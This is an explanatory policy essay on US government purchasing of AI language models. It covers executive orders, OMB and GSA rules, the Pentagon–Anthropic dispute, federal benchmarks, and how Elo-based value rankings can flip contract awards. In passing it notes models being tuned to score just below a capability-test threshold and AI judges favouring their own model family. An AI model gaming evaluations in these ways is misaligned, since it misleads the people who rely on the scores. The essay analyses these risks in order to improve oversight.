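*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, lets agencies buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't slant its answers towards a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. As an example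 of bias, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures.

The order gives one example of a dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion". The budget office's memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies how to apply the order, repeats the neutrality principle without the example. Two honest testers could easily disagree about what neutrality requires and score the same answer differently. For example, one might read a paragraph on systemic racism as history and the other as dogma.

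Under the memorandum, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and benchmark scores
- guides for users
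- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the model's system prompt, its content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One such test compares the model's answers to paired prompts, such as a request for a speech praising a politician from one party and the same request for a politician from the other.

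Under the memorandum, agencies must make these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. Neither document sets a pass mark for neutrality, so a company could lose a contract over slant without anyone having stated how much is allowed.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first complaint seems right, because a vendor that runs five bias tests can submit only the most flattering result, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to repeat the test.

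None of these federal documents calls for a peer-derived score, in which the ranked models judge one another. But a footnote in the memorandum allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if the solicitation lists this as an evaluation factor. So an agency could probably give points for a model's place in a value ranking without a new rule. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

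### From policy to contract clause

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, drafted a standard clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contracting officers would have had to insert it in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, objected that the draft didn't define that term.

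In June the GSA narrowed the clause to large language models that process government data (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It also capped what a vendor would pay for the removal of its model and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination (Crowell & Moring (2026), in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had objections in August, including to the terms on unbiased AI and the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

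The GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a "deviation", a way to use new contract terms before formal rulemaking (Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles (2026), *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*).

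Another gap is that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate offers, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). An agency could ask a chatbot to help score bids in a competition that the chatbot's developer has entered. AI judges often favour answers from their own family of models, so a rule against using them in such competitions would be a sensible start.

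### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how far a buyer and a developer can disagree about which behaviour is good. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how it began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

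Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems from threats such as sabotage.

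The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged its action in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a security risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

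Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation stands. The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report published by Prensa Libre.

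A value ranking would not have settled this argument. Claude's answers might score well under a constitution that rewards refusing to help with autonomous killing, but place it near the bottom under one that rewards carrying out any lawful order. The California court also noted that the two restrictions were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A buyer who tested only the model's answers, without reading the contract, could therefore have missed them.

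The same court said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. But it ruled the much broader punishment unlawful, including the ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic. A public body that rejects a model for its values should be able to show that it is choosing a product, not punishing a company for its opinions. Publishing its criteria before the bids arrive would help it show this.

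### Government bodies that measure models

Federal agencies don't have to rely on private rankings for everything. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, announced its AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. That should make the test harder to game. Unlike Arena, NIST doesn't depend on AI developers for income. But its staff work for the executive branch, so a NIST score for ideological neutrality would invite suspicion whenever a new administration took office.

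Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a second federal test, a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. The government asks participating developers to hand over any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The benchmark measures capability rather than behavior, so it isn't a value ranking, but it is a useful comparison because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

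Mingyan Liu criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because one office fills both roles without an outside check, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch its errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This review would take time, but it would add a second opinion without making the test public.

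In September 2026 federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had revealed about their safety tests of frontier models. The group Protect Democracy criticised the testing framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported allegations that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. Officials could misuse a secret test. This doesn't show that they have, but secrecy makes the allegation hard to disprove.

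The reasons for keeping a cyber benchmark secret apply much less to a test of values. Cyber tasks might teach attackers something, and developers could train on them or adjust a model to score just below the threshold. An agency testing values has to keep its exact prompts private, but it can publish the definition of neutrality, the scoring method and each bidder's result without helping anyone break into a network. If it kept those secret too, a losing bidder couldn't tell whether it lost because of a low score or a political decision.

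### A fourth bidder changes the winner

Even an accurate and honest value ranking can cause trouble once an agency converts it into points. Here is an invented purchase in which price and quality together count for 80 per cent of the total and values for 20. The agency takes each bidder's Elo score from a value ranking and rescales it so that the highest bidder gets 100 and the lowest gets 0:

total = 0.8 × price-and-quality score + 0.2 × 100 × (Elo − lowest Elo) / (highest Elo − lowest Elo).

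Three companies bid at first. Then W enters, with a poor product and a low value score, and nothing else changes.

| Bidder | Price and quality | Elo | Total with three bidders | Total with four bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 1530 | **76.0** | 76.0 |
| Y | 82 | 1490 | 75.6 | **80.6** |
| Z | 80 | 1450 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| W | 40 | 1370 | | 32.0 |

W has no chance of winning, but its bid moves the contract from X to Y. Before W entered, the Elo scores ran from 1450 to 1530, and Y was halfway up that range, which earned it 10 of the 20 points for values. With W at the bottom, the range is twice as wide and Y is three-quarters of the way up, which earns it 15. Each Elo point is now worth half as much, so X's lead over Y on values no longer makes up for Y's better price and quality.

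The agency's formula alone caused this reversal, since the Elo scores stayed the same. EigenBench's results show that adding a model to a peer-derived ranking can also change the scores themselves, so the two effects could combine.

Agencies often buy AI through resellers, so Y's developer could also manipulate the formula by encouraging a reseller to offer a cheap, badly behaved model. X wins again if the agency rejects bids with a quality score below 50 before it calculates the values points, so the order of two routine steps could decide who gets the contract.

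A fixed scale solves this problem. The agency could announce in advance that an Elo score of 1300 earns no points and 1600 earns all 20. Y would then win by 78.3 to 71.3, whether or not W took part. But the agency has to choose the ends of the scale, and X wins only if those ends are less than about 83 Elo points apart. By choosing them, the agency decides how much quality it would give up for better values. It should make that decision openly and before it sees the bids.

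### Small differences and large contracts

With three bidders, X beats Y by only 0.4 points. If Y's Elo score were 1492 instead of 1490, Y would win. Few value rankings are precise enough to distinguish those two scores.

Suppose the Elo scores in the table are the true ones, and each measurement adds random noise with a standard deviation of ten points. If the ranking's organiser repeated the measurement many times, X would score higher than Y on values more than 99 per cent of the time, so X's higher place would be statistically significant. Yet Y would win the contract in about 45 per cent of the repeats.

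Before signing a contract, an agency can recalculate the bids' totals with each score moved up and down within its margin of error, as a losing bidder would probably do in a protest. If the winner changes, the agency should treat the bids as tied on values and choose between them using a criterion it can measure better.

### A rank for a model that the agency no longer uses

A rank describes one version of a model on the day of the test. If a developer replaces its model every three months, the version that won a three-year contract will do about a twelfth of the work. Nobody has ranked the newer versions for this buyer, though they may well be better. M-26-04 tells agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features or components. These disclosures cost less than a new test, but they cover only what the vendor chose to measure.

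The government may not get the ranked version even at the start of a contract. Anthropic sold national security customers models called Claude Gov, which had different safeguards from the commercial version. In 2025 some staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because the agency was using the commercial model, which wasn't tailored to government work. A ranking of one version would have been a poor guide to the other.

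Agencies also run the model inside their own software and add their own instructions. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, a defence official told Vincent (2026) that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents. Missing features affect a model's usefulness, but system prompts can change its character just as much. A contract could deal with these problems by naming the exact version, requiring notice before any replacement and letting the agency keep the old version until the new one passes the same tests.

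### Many agencies, one model

If hundreds of agencies score bids partly on the same ranking, many will end up with the same model. Before 2008, rules that tied investors to credit ratings similarly pushed thousands of institutions towards the same securities.

Suppose each of five models has a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and the faults are independent. If 100 agencies all buy the top-ranked model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them are affected. If 20 agencies buy each model, the chance that at least some agencies are affected rises to about 23 per cent, but the chance that all 100 are affected falls to about one in three million. On average, five agencies are affected in either case. Models from different companies often share mistakes, so spreading the purchases would reduce the risk of a government-wide fault by less than these figures suggest.

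Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Some other model might have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with an inferior tool. Michael is a party to the dispute, but his point about dependence is sound. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, even under strong political pressure to move quickly.

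State and local governments face a similar risk through shared purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), this saves money but can lock many governments into the same terms, and some contracts last a decade or more. The paper's analysis of thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that only 2.4 per cent of the provisions dealt with fairness and accountability.

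Using one model has advantages too. Agencies can share the cost of testing it, and when someone finds a fault, one repair fixes it everywhere. A government could keep much of this benefit by approving three or four models and making sure essential services can switch between them.

### A fixed minimum or the agency's own tasks

A fixed minimum avoids the problem with the fourth bidder, and it needn't push every agency towards the same model, since several may pass. But agencies can't base the minimum on a relative score such as EigenBench's, because a score of 1500 would be easy to reach in a weak group of models and hard in a strong one. They have to base it on something countable, such as how often a model invents a legal citation.

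Chance also affects a fixed minimum standard. Suppose the agency allows serious errors in at most six of 300 test tasks, or 2 per cent. A model with a true error rate of 3 per cent would still pass about one time in five. The risk grows if a vendor can retake the test until it passes, so the agency should limit attempts and keep every result.

An agency can find out how a model behaves in the job it will do by testing it on the agency's own tasks. A tax office could use anonymised questions from taxpayers, its own system prompt and graders who know tax law. M-26-04 supports this kind of tailoring, noting that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Michael said that the Pentagon's models had different strengths depending on the mission, which is a reason to distrust any single ranking.

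The main drawback is cost. If graders spend ten minutes on each answer, grading four bidders on 300 tasks takes 200 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $20,000, or 2 per cent of a $1 million contract. That contract size is about the median among more than 600 state AI contracts that the Federation of American Scientists examined. A small town that spends $30,000 on a chatbot couldn't justify $20,000 for grading, but it could use the results of a larger agency with similar work.

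Agency tests also miss rare failures. A model that makes no serious errors in 300 tasks could still make them in nearly 1 per cent of tasks. And staff bring their own views of what counts as a kind or neutral answer.

An agency could set a fixed limit on serious errors, test every bidder against it on the agency's own tasks, and then use price and quality to choose among those that pass. A value ranking could still help the agency decide which behaviours to test most closely, without counting towards any bidder's score.
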